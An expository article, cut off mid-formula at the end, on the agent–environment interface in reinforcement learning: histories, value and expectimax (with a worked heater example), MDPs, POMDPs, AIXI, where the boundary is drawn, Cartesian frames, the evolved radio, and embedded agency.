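# The agent–environment interface and the assumption of finitely many percepts and actions

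## What are an agent, an environment, a percept and an action in a formal model?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives signals from its surroundings, called its environment, and sends signals back, usually in pursuit of some goal. In formal models, at each step the agent sends one signal, called an action, and the environment returns one, called a percept. The set of possible actions and the set of possible percepts together make up the agent–environment interface. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, starts from such an interface. Most of these models also assume that both sets are finite, which is clearly true of the moves in a chess game but less clear for what a robot sees or how hard it turns a wheel.

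The scheme has more than one origin. Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, contributed the idea of a control circuit with an input, an output and an internal state. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, still calls his version the "cybernetic agent model". Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes an agent by its agent function, which maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action. The standard reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), opens its chapter on finite Markov decision processes, a restricted class of environments, with the agent–environment interface. Hutter's model does not have that restriction, so the next percept may depend on everything that has happened since the first step.

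### Signals and histories

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines the general version using a set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of percepts. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Leike's example is a robot. Its actions are the movements of the motors in its limbs and wheels and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations are the data from its cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

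Authors differ on the details, but the differences mostly don't matter. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, allows the reward to be part of the percept or to come from a separate function that scores the situation, and holds that the two set-ups are equivalent under mild assumptions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, leave reward out of the interface and define the interface as a pair of finite sets, actions and observations, with at least two members each. A signal with only one possible value would carry no information. Leike has the agent move first, whereas Majeed has the environment do so because real systems usually start from some definite configuration to which the agent then reacts. It also matters little if the available actions change over time. Majeed puts every action that is ever available into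 one large set and lets the environment ignore or penalise an action that makes no sense at the moment.

The history is the finite sequence of actions and percepts exchanged so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_te_t$. The number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. With two actions and two percepts, each step has four possible exchanges, so there are 16 possible histories of two steps and more than a million of ten steps.

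### How a policy and an environment generate a history

A policy $\pi$ maps each history to a probability distribution over the next action. An environment $\mu$ maps each history and next action to a probability distribution over the next percept. Leike usually does not distinguish between an agent and its policy, since the policy determines how the agent acts after every history.

Neither rule assigns a probability to a history by itself. The environment, for instance, gives no odds on what the agent will do. Together they do, by the chain rule of probability:

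$$\mu^{\pi}(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\;\mu(e_k\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history before step $k$. Each step contributes two factors, the probability that the policy picks this action after that history and the probability that the environment then returns this percept. If the policy is deterministic, each of its factors is zero or one, so the probability of any history it can produce is the product of the environment's factors.

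A percept can depend on the present action and on any past actions, however long ago, but not on future ones. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a tutorial that prepares readers for a newer theory of learning under uncertainty, illustrates the dependence on the past with a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. A lever might deliver seeds for certain if the bird did not step on it last time, and with probability 0.5 if it did. The definition of an environment already allows the same action to have different odds of producing seeds after different histories.

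Hutter describes the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent's output tape is the environment's input tape, and vice versa. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. In each cycle, the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. Leike calls this kind of model dualistic because the two sides affect each other only through actions and percepts. He notes that this separation is accurate for a chess program but often false for a machine in the real world.

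The agent and the environment are similar machines, and Hutter remarks on the symmetry. In Abel and colleagues' definitions, an agent takes a history that ends in an observation and returns a distribution over actions, while an environment takes a history that ends in an action and returns a distribution over observations. They point out that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. A room with an electric heater would then count as an agent whose actions are "cold" and "warm", and whose observations are the positions of the switch.

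Abel and colleagues study an agent's empowerment, the degree to which its actions can influence what it later observes, and its plasticity, the degree to which its observations can influence what it later does. They can prove that the plasticity of the agent equals the empowerment of the environment because the agent and the environment are interchangeable in the formal model.

Reward breaks the symmetry between agent and environment, because only the agent receives it. Hutter's reason for this is practical. He says that humans will eventually be the environment with which the machine communicates, and that they want to dictate to the machine what is good, not the reverse. He adds that the environment may also learn from the agent but is not forced to.

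### Value and the best action

A policy is good to the extent that it brings in reward over time. Since the sum of rewards over an endless run may be infinite, Leike gives the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k\ge 0$, the discount, and requires the weights to have a finite sum. The value of a policy after a given history is the expected weighted sum of the rewards still to come, divided by the weight still to come:

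$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Bigl(\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\Bigr),\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

The expectation is over histories, with probabilities given by the product formula. The division is a convenience that keeps every value between 0 and 1 when every reward is in that range. The most common choice of weights is geometric, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ with $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the next 44 steps carry just over 99 per cent of the remaining weight, so later rewards cannot change the value by as much as 0.01.

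A policy is optimal if, after every history, no other policy has a higher value. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is at most ε below the best possible value.

If the environment is known, one can find the best action by working backwards from a last step $m$. Write $W_k(h_{<k})$ for the largest expected weighted reward obtainable from step $k$ to step $m$, without the division by $\Gamma$, and set it to zero once step $m$ is over. Then

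$$W_k(h_{<k})=\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\mu(e_k\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\,\bigl(\gamma_k r_k+W_{k+1}(h_{<k}\,a_ke_k)\bigr)$$

For each action, average over the percepts that might follow, counting both the reward that arrives at once and the best that one can do afterwards; then take the action with the highest average. Substituting the formula into itself until the last step gives one long expression in which maxima and sums alternate:

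$$\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;(\gamma_k r_k+\dots+\gamma_m r_m)\prod_{i=k}^{m}\mu(e_i\mid h_{<i}\,a_i)$$

Any action that attains the outermost maximum is a best action now. Hutter says this procedure is essentially the expectimax algorithm, a standard way to search a tree in which the agent's choices alternate with chance events. For an endless run, Leike takes the limit as $m$ grows.

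The maximum over $a_{k+1}$ is to the right of the sum over $e_k$ because the agent receives $e_k$ before choosing $a_{k+1}$, so its choice can depend on that percept. Moving all the maxima to the front would describe an agent that fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and follows it whatever percepts it receives.

### A heater, worked through

Suppose an agent controls a heater in a room. It has two actions, off and on, and two observations, cold and warm. The reward is higher when the room is warm and lower when the heater uses electricity. It is 1 if the room is warm after a step with the heater off, 0.7 if it is warm after a step with the heater on, 0.3 if it is cold after a step with the heater off, and 0 if it is cold after a step with the heater on. Each percept is a pair containing an observation and a reward, such as (warm, 0.7). The probability of each observation depends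 on the previous observation and the action, as follows.

| Previous observation | Action | Warm next: chance (reward) | Cold next: chance (reward) | Expected reward of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | off | 0.5 (1) | 0.5 (0.3) | 0.65 |
| warm | on | 0.9 (0.7) | 0.1 (0) | 0.63 |
| cold | off | 0.1 (1) | 0.9 (0.3) | 0.37 |
| cold | on | 0.7 (0.7) | 0.3 (0) | 0.49 |

The room starts cold, the agent acts twice, and there is no discount, so every weight is 1.

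The calculation starts with the second and last step, where only the immediate reward matters. If the room is warm, off is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 and on is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so off is slightly better. If the room is cold, on is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and off is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, so on is better.

Now the first step, with these two numbers as the worth of what follows:

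- on: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.65) + 0.3 × (0 + 0.49) = 0.945 + 0.147 = 1.092
- off: 0.1 × (1 + 0.65) + 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.49) = 0.165 + 0.711 = 0.876

The agent should switch the heater on, then switch it off if the room has become warm and leave it on otherwise. Choosing on rather than off at the first step gives 0.12 more reward on that step and 0.216 more over both steps. The extra 0.096 arises because switching on raises the chance of a warm room at the second step by 0.6, and a warm room is then worth 0.16 more than a cold one (0.65 against 0.49).

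The product formula gives the same total by another route. Of the 16 possible two-step histories, this policy can produce only four.

| History | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| on, warm, off, warm | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 1.7 |
| on, warm, off, cold | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 1.0 |
| on, cold, on, warm | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.7 |
| on, cold, on, cold | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0 |

Multiplying each total by its probability and adding the results gives 0.595 + 0.35 + 0.147 + 0 = 1.092 again. An agent that chose each action by tossing a fair coin could produce all 16 histories. It would produce the first one in the table with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0875, and the agent's expected total reward would be 0.944.

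Moving the maxima to the front means fixing the sequence of actions in advance, which lowers the expected value in this example. The best fixed sequence is on, on, which is worth 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.63) + 0.3 × 0.49 = 1.078. This is 0.014 less than the agent can expect if it looks at the thermometer before its second choice. The difference is small because off and on are nearly equally good in a warm room.

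### Bandits, MDPs, POMDPs and AIXI

The familiar problems of reinforcement learning are special cases, which differ in how much of the history the environment's rule uses.

In a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines, the agent observes only its reward, and the probability of each reward depends only on the latest action. The bird's levers form a bandit if each gives a reward with a fixed probability. If the agent does not know these probabilities, it still faces the difficulty of deciding how often to try a lever that looks worse so far.

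In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action. The observation then contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future, and is called the state. The heater is an MDP with two states. Whether a problem is an MDP can depend on what counts as a percept. Leike notes that most games for the Atari 2600, an old video console often used as a test bed, become MDPs if the last four frames of the screen together count as one percept. A single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving.

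A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, also has a state that sums up the past and changes with each action, but the agent does not see it. The agent receives only a percept whose probability depends on the state. If the heated room has a window that someone else opens and closes, and the agent has no sensor for it, a cold reading has two possible explanations. The agent can tell them apart only by using its earlier percepts and actions. Several cold readings in a row with the heater on suggest that the window is open.

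In general, there may be no such summary, and the history itself has to serve as the state. It always can, because the agent has no other information. Leike describes the history as a sufficient statistic for the past and says that in general there is no simpler one. Any environment can be treated as a POMDP by taking the set of all histories as its set of states. But then the agent never returns to a state, because every step makes the history longer, and there are infinitely many states even with finitely many percepts and actions.

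Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that MDPs are the wrong starting point for agents that are meant to keep learning forever, because the usual theory assumes that an agent can revisit earlier states or start again. The real world does not allow this. For example, a reader cannot return to the state they were in before reading a given sentence. Bowling and Elelimy let the environment be any rule over histories that fits the interface. They use a finite set of states only to group histories that the agent treats alike, so these states imply nothing about how the environment works. Majeed similarly thinks the real world is too messy to model as a finite MDP from the outset, though an agent may do well with a simplified picture of it that happens to be one.

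All the calculations with the heater took the environment's probabilities as known. AIXI is Hutter's theoretical agent for when they are unknown. It chooses actions by the same max-and-sum formula, with complete histories as states, but replaces the true environment $\mu$ with a weighted mixture of all computable environments. The weight of an environment $\nu$ is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. As percepts come in, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the environments that gave them high probability. Hutter offered AIXI as a mathematical definition of the most intelligent unbiased agent, though no program can compute its choices. Leike disputes in his thesis that AIXI is optimal. A program's length depends on the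 programming language, and he proves that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly.

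## Who decides where the agent ends and the environment begins?

Bandits, MDPs and AIXI all take a set of actions and a set of percepts as given. Someone has to choose these sets, and for a physical machine there is usually more than one sensible choice.

A robot that fetches boxes in a warehouse has wheels, a gripper, a camera and a computer. Planning software on the computer decides where to go next, and control software turns that decision into commands for the motors. An engineer could draw the line between agent and environment in at least three places.

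| Where the line is | The agent | Actions | Percepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the body | the whole machine | forces of the wheels on the floor and of the gripper on a box | light that reaches the lens, pressure on the bumper |
| At the motor commands | all the software | voltages for the motors | camera images, wheel-speed readings, battery level |
| At the planning software | the planner alone | "go to shelf 12", "pick up the box", "recharge" | "arrived", "path blocked", "battery low" |

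Suppose a gear slips in the robot. If the boundary is at the body, the fault is inside the agent, which fails to do what its policy prescribes. If the boundary is at the motor commands, the slip is part of the environment, and the same voltage sometimes moves the robot less far. If the agent is only the planner, the only sign it receives may be that "arrived" comes a little late. The choice of boundary also changes the length of a step. A motor command may last a hundredth of a second, while a step of the planner may last until the robot reaches the shelf.

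Where the engineer places the boundary also partly determines whether the finiteness assumption is true of this robot. The planner has a finite list of instructions, whereas the forces on the floor form a continuum.

### The limit of control

Sutton and Barto usually draw the line inside the body, and count a robot's motors and sensors as part of its environment. Their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* they describe the boundary as "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". A Rubik's cube is part of the environment even for someone who knows exactly how it works, and that person may still be unable to solve it. Sutton and Barto also put the calculation of the reward outside the agent, even if the agent knows the formula, because the reward defines the task and the agent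 must not be able to change it at will. They add that the line can be in different places for different purposes, and one complicated robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary.

The rule is easy to apply when the agent has full control or none, so partial control tests it better. Suppose the warehouse planner can request a fast or a slow trip, but a separate safety controller allows a fast trip only with probability 0.8 and otherwise slows the robot down because people are nearby. A fast trip is worth 1 and a slow trip 0.5. If the action is the request, requesting a fast trip is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the action is the actual speed, the model contains a policy that always travels fast and has a value of 1, but the robot cannot carry out that policy. Calculating the best value makes sense only if the agent can take every action in the model. Sutton and Barto's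 rule correctly treats the request as the action and the speed as something the agent learns afterwards.

Absolute control is a harder condition to meet. If the request travels through a cable that sometimes fails, absolute control ends before the cable, at the number the planner writes into memory. A memory fault could change that number too. Applied strictly, the rule moves the boundary inwards until the agent controls only the choice itself, which is free because the model defines it that way. An engineer has to draw the boundary somewhere, presumably where failures are rare enough to ignore, but the rule does not specify how rare that is.

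Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. A robot that has learned to position its gripper precisely could treat "gripper above the box" as an action, though at first it could only observe whether the gripper had ended up there. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, only greater control, not greater understanding, would justify moving the boundary.

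### When preprocessing changes sides

Engineers often shrink the screen image of an Atari game before they feed it to a neural network. The shrinking can count as part of the environment or part of the agent. Jiang (2019) examines this choice in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. Many learning algorithms run the same way under either choice, because the network receives the same numbers, but many of the guarantees that theorists have proved for these algorithms depend on where the boundary is drawn.

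Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and one available action, which earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can represent only one prediction of the reward, 0.5 in both situations. If we instead treat the step that merges A and B as part of the environment, there is only one situation, where the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and 0.5 is the correct expected reward. The learner's data and behaviour are the same in both descriptions.

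A standard type of guarantee, leaving out errors from limited data, is

$$v\;\ge\; v^{*}-2\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}}$$

Here $v$ is the value of the learned policy, $v^{*}$ is the best possible value, $C$ measures how well the data cover the available actions, and $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the mean squared error of the best prediction the learner can represent. With one action, $C=1$ and $v^*=0.5$. If there is one situation, the error is zero and the guaranteed value is 0.5. If there are two, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 each time, so the mean squared error is 0.25 and the guaranteed value is only $0.5-2\sqrt{0.25}=-0.5$, which is uninformative because no reward is below zero. The learner gets 0.5 on average in both cases.

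Jiang addresses this by replacing assumptions about every state with assumptions about averages over the data. The prediction of 0.5 is right on average, so the new guarantee is 0.5 wherever we draw the line between agent and environment. Jiang extends the method to fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that estimates the long-term value of actions by repeated regression on recorded data. He does not want theorists to abandon the older analysis, which is mathematically easier.

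The expected reward of a fixed policy from the start of a run does not depend on the line either, because one can run the policy many times and average the rewards, but the optimal policy and the best possible value do. In the extreme case, one can put every future chance event, including the output of a simulator's random-number generator, into the environment's initial state. The environment is then deterministic, and its optimal policy is that of an agent that knows the outcome of every chance event in advance.

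The choice of boundary also affects some algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search tries out many continuations from the current state, so it has to return a simulator to that state repeatedly. If it does so by copying the simulator's whole memory, it plans with information that an agent looking at the screen does not have. Jiang shows that this can make an expert useless as a teacher. In his example, a run ends in one of two states, and the final action that earns the reward is different in each. An expert that can tell the states apart always gets the reward, whatever it did earlier. A learner that cannot tell them apart needs to use its earlier actions to improve its odds, but it cannot learn this from the expert's demonstrations because the expert had no reason to do it.

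Jiang's point about unchanged algorithms applies to different descriptions of the same machine. But if an engineer stops shrinking the images, the network receives different input and may well learn something different.

### One set of worlds, several agents

One can also study all the possible lines between agent and environment instead of choosing one at the start. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Scott Garrabrant objects that traditional models take the agent and the environment as basic, with a stable relation between inputs and outputs, and assume one way of dividing the world into variables. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start from a set $W$ of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over $W$ consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that gives a world for every pair of options. If $A$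 and $E$ are small, one can write the frame as a table, like this one for the warehouse robot in front of an automatic door.

| | Door open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot drives** | robot gets through | robot hits the door |
| **Robot waits** | robot stands at an open door | robot stands at a closed door |

The same four worlds also fit a frame in which the agent is the door's controller and the robot is part of the environment.

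| | Robot drives | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Door open** | robot gets through | robot stands at an open door |
| **Door closed** | robot hits the door | robot stands at a closed door |

Garrabrant and colleagues call this the dual of the original frame. One could also treat the robot and the door as a single agent, which gives a frame with four rows and one column. Nothing in the list of worlds makes any of these frames the correct one.

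The options also depend on how finely one describes the worlds. If the description of a world includes only whether the door is open, both rows of the robot's table are "open, closed". Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames that differ only in duplicate rows or columns as equivalent, so at this level of description the robot effectively has one option, while the door's controller still has two.

They relate frames to each other with pairs of functions called morphisms. A morphism from a frame $(A,E,\cdot)$ to a frame $(B,F,\star)$ consists of a function $g$ from $A$ to $B$ and a function $h$ from $F$ back to $E$, such that $a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f$ for every $a$ and $f$. In their example, a driver rates a seaside road 1, 5 and 7 in rainy, cloudy and sunny weather, and a highway 5 in any weather. She then discovers a country road, which she rates 6 in any weather. Mapping each old road and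 each kind of weather to itself gives a morphism from the old frame to the new one. There is no morphism in the opposite direction, because the old frame contains no rating of 6.

The definition does not need the finiteness assumption, because it allows infinitely many rows and columns. It also has no steps, percepts or histories. To describe an agent that acts over time, one could let each row stand for a whole policy. Within any one frame, though, the agent is still separate from the environment and free to choose any row. The framework can be used to compare different boundaries between agent and environment, but it still requires a boundary, which is a difficulty for agents that are themselves computed by their environment.

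### Does being an agent depend on the line?

If the line can move, whether a system is an agent at all may also be a matter of choice. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that it is. They use a definition from the philosophy of biology, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice.

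In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick may use it to feel or to push things, and whether one counts the stick as part of the person might depend on the activity. Another question is whether something is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not seem to be the source of its fall. But formal methods for finding the source start from a causal model, and choosing different variables for the model can change the answer.

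Goals are even less definite. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for every outcome, because every behaviour is then optimal. We need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to rule out meaningless goals. Adaptation is also ambiguous. A fixed policy that gives different actions for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the policy counts.

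Abel and colleagues call these four choices together a reference frame, and conclude that any measurement of agency has to be relative to one. They acknowledge that they have neither defined frames mathematically nor proved the claim. Their argument also has a gap, because they support it with statements about "many" or "nearly all" systems, and for the source of action only with the existence of some cases. A dog might count as an agent under every reasonable frame and a rock under none. Measuring their agency would then still require a frame, but the choice of frame would not affect the answer.

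Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. They discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that one should treat a system as having goals when this helps to explain or predict its behavior. Gravity and the slope already explain a rock's path downhill, so treating the rock as having a goal adds nothing. If usefulness is a good way to select a frame, some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues leave the selection of frames to future work. They also anticipate the objection that moving the boundary merely changes which system one is talking about, and reply that the other three conditions are enough for their argument. I think their argument supports the more modest claim that anyone who calls a system an agent should specify its boundary and the standards they are using.

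In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues suggest a test that requires fewer choices. Once the interface is fixed, a system is an agent if and only if its observations can influence its actions and its actions can influence its observations. But their definitions are symmetric between agent and environment, so the environment passes the test whenever the agent does.

### Memory outside the agent

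Where the boundary is drawn also affects how much an agent needs to store. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) treats a robot's camera as a part of the environment that the designer controls. If the camera takes larger images than the robot can handle, a fixed function reduces them before they reach the agent. The designer can then change what the agent receives without changing the task.

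Martin and colleagues define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that a different observation occurred earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she sees the folded page later, she can infer that she saw it unfolded before. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be removed from it without losing information about the next observation.

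Martin and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulated 13 × 13 grid in which an agent has to find a goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and it receives images in which only faint noise distinguishes one cell from another. They compared agents that could see the shortest path on the floor with agents that could not, and ran each combination thirty times. With the path, a linear learner with 16 weights per action earned more total reward than one with 64 weights per action without it. Without the path, linear learners with fewer than 256 weights per action could not reach the goal.

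Further experiments replaced the shortest path with a slightly longer one, a misleading one that veers away near the goal, a random one, or a set of landmarks. In each case, at least one linear learner did at least as well as a larger one on the empty grid. Small neural networks showed the same effect with everything except the misleading path. In a final experiment, the agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. A linear learner with 256 weights per action again passed the test, but the evidence at 400 weights was not statistically significant.

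A visible shortest path is a doubtful example of memory, since the agent did not make it and it shows the solution. The results with random paths and landmarks are more convincing, because following those would not lead to the goal. The fading trail comes closest to an external memory of the agent's own past, but only one size of agent clearly benefited in this way. Another complication is that the linear learners with fewer weights also received smaller images, so the comparison varies both what an agent can see and how much it can store.

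### Letting a language model design the interface

A person usually chooses what an agent observes and what it is rewarded for. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, automate both choices with a system called LIMEN. They use "interface" to mean a pair of programs, one that turns a simulator's state into observations and one that computes the reward.

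A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a description of the task and the simulator and writes both programs. The observations can contain up to 512 numbers. LIMEN then trains new agents with this pair and measures how often they succeed. To get a new version, LIMEN gives the model an earlier pair, its success rate and information about other attempts. Each search tries 30 pairs. LIMEN keeps an archive of pairs that differ in the number of observations and the complexity of the reward program, so that the search does not keep refining one design.

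Picking the best of 30 noisy results tends to exaggerate success, so Jaswal and colleagues trained ten new agents with the best pair for each task.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy grid | pick up a particular object among others | 99% |
| Medium grid | put one object next to another | 99% |
| Hard grid | complete several steps in order across several rooms | 85% |
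| Robot arm | follow a moving point with a mean error below 2 cm | 45% |
| Four-legged robot | stay upright and near its starting point despite pushes | 48% |

The retraining was worthwhile. The best pair for the robot arm had a success rate of 67 per cent during the search, compared with 45 per cent in the table.

Jaswal and colleagues also ran searches that changed only the observations or only the reward. On the medium and hard grids, new rewards with the original observations gave success rates of 19 and 1 per cent. With the arm, however, new observations with the original reward never succeeded, while new rewards alone reached 70 per cent, which was better than changing both. They attribute this to the complexity of the observations that the language model wrote, which contained 174 numbers even for the easy grid.

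The feedback was essential. When the language model wrote 30 pairs independently, without feedback on earlier ones, they succeeded on average 2.1 per cent of the time on the medium grid and 0.8 per cent on the hard one. Even with feedback, the search is unreliable on difficult tasks. Of five searches on the hard grid, two found pairs with success rates of 76 and 69 per cent, and three stayed below 10 per cent. The 85 per cent in the table comes from one of the successful searches.

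LIMEN also needs access to the simulator's internal state, which a robot in a real warehouse would not have, and a person still has to define success. The search does not change the set of actions that the simulator's designers chose.

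## What does the model leave out when the agent is part of its environment?

The dualistic model assumes that an agent sends only actions to its environment and receives only percepts from it, wherever an engineer draws the line between them. Leike counts chess, Go and video games among the cases where this holds. In chess, the opponent sees only the program's moves, and no move on the board can alter the program.

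A real agent, however, runs on a physical machine. The computer in the warehouse robot gives off heat, draws current and stores its program in a form that others can read, though none of these is on the list of actions. The environment can also act directly on the agent, as when a fall damages the computer, an engineer edits the program, or a factory installs the same program in a thousand other robots.

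The dualistic model can represent some of these effects. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut past a furnace. The shortcut earns an extra reward of 1, but half the time the heat destroys the computer and the robot loses the 10 it would have earned later. In a model that ignores the heat, the shortcut is worth 11 and the detour 10. If the environment has a state "computer destroyed", in which no action has any effect, the shortcut is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and the agent correctly takes the detour. The agent cannot learn this from its own experience, though, because it stops learning once the computer fails.

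Effects that depend on the agent's program are harder to include. Suppose a guard reads the robot's program each morning and opens the gate only if the program would stop for people. Two programs may then receive different percepts after the same history and action. An environment $\mu(e\mid h\,a)$ depends only on the history and the action, so no single environment describes the guard. One could define a different environment for each program, but the max-and-sum formula compares actions within a single environment.

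### The evolved radio

Designers may also not know all the channels. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to make ten transistors oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors, which normally set the timing. A computer connected the transistors through a board of programmable switches and measured each circuit's output. An evolutionary algorithm then varied and recombined the designs with the best scores. Transistors rarely start to oscillate by chance, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

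Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, which were steady enough during a two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only with an oscilloscope connected, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

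Nobody had given these circuits a radio receiver or a sensor for soldering irons. The circuits were barely agents, since the evolutionary algorithm did the selecting, but the algorithm had no information about radio either. It favoured circuits that used the signals because they scored higher. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance how the environment can affect the sensors. When Layzell simulated one of the working oscillators, including the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuit, it did not oscillate.

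### Embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats undeclared channels as part of a larger problem. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who is inside the world she is trying to change. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but there is no comparable theory for Emmy. She has no well-defined inputs and outputs, partly because the world may contain copies of her that make the same choices. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, whereas a Bayesian agent starts with many complete hypotheses. She can reason about and improve herself, so she needs to make sure that her later versions keep her goals. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and some of her parts may end up working against her. It is also unclear what it means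 for her to choose. If she can work out that she will take action A, then action B has probability zero, and the usual formula for the probability of a result $e$ given B, $P(e\mid B)=P(e\text{ and }B)/P(B)$, becomes 0/0.

### When actions are evidence

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, keep the actions and percepts but add a hidden state $s$ that can influence both. The agent's own action then tells it something about the hidden state, and there are two ways to calculate what an action will lead to:

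$$\text{evidential: }\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)\qquad\qquad\text{causal: }\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the hidden state, and causal decision theory does not. In a dualistic model, the hidden state can influence the action only through the history, so the two theories' formulas agree.

Suppose two robots of the same make share a charging point, and each must choose a short or a long charge without knowing the other's choice. If both choose short, each earns 3. If both choose long, each earns 1. If they choose differently, the one with the short charge earns 0 and the other earns 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each robot earns more by choosing long whatever the other does, but both earn less if both choose long than if both choose short. The hidden state is which version of the software both robots run. In the considerate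 version, each robot independently chooses a short charge with probability 0.9, and in the greedy version with probability 0.1. Each robot initially considers the two versions equally likely.

| | Chance that the other chooses short | Worth of short | Worth of long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.82 after short, 0.18 after long | 0.82 × 3 = 2.46 | 0.18 × 5 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.72 |
| Causal | 0.5 in both cases | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 |

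A short charge raises the probability of the considerate version to 0.9, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An evidential agent therefore chooses the short charge, and a causal agent chooses the long one.

Evidential reasoning can also go wrong here, despite its appeal. Everitt and colleagues discuss a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Stroking a kitten is then evidence of having the parasite, so an agent following evidential decision theory would avoid it, even though stroking a kitten doesn't cause infection.

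To avoid dividing by zero, Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability after every history the model allows. They acknowledge that the environment might modify the agent's algorithm so that the agent doesn't act as it planned. But they study only problems that arise in planning, and assume the model is accurate in the relevant ways.

### AIXI as a predictor of its own actions

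AIXI predicts percepts but treats its own actions as given. A less dualistic variant, joint AIXI, would predict both in the same way. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note that researchers usually assume this approach fails but have not proved it.

Joint AIXI has a single mixture over the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$. Its hypotheses $\nu_i$ are all the processes whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, and each has an initial weight $w_i$. The prediction for the next percept is

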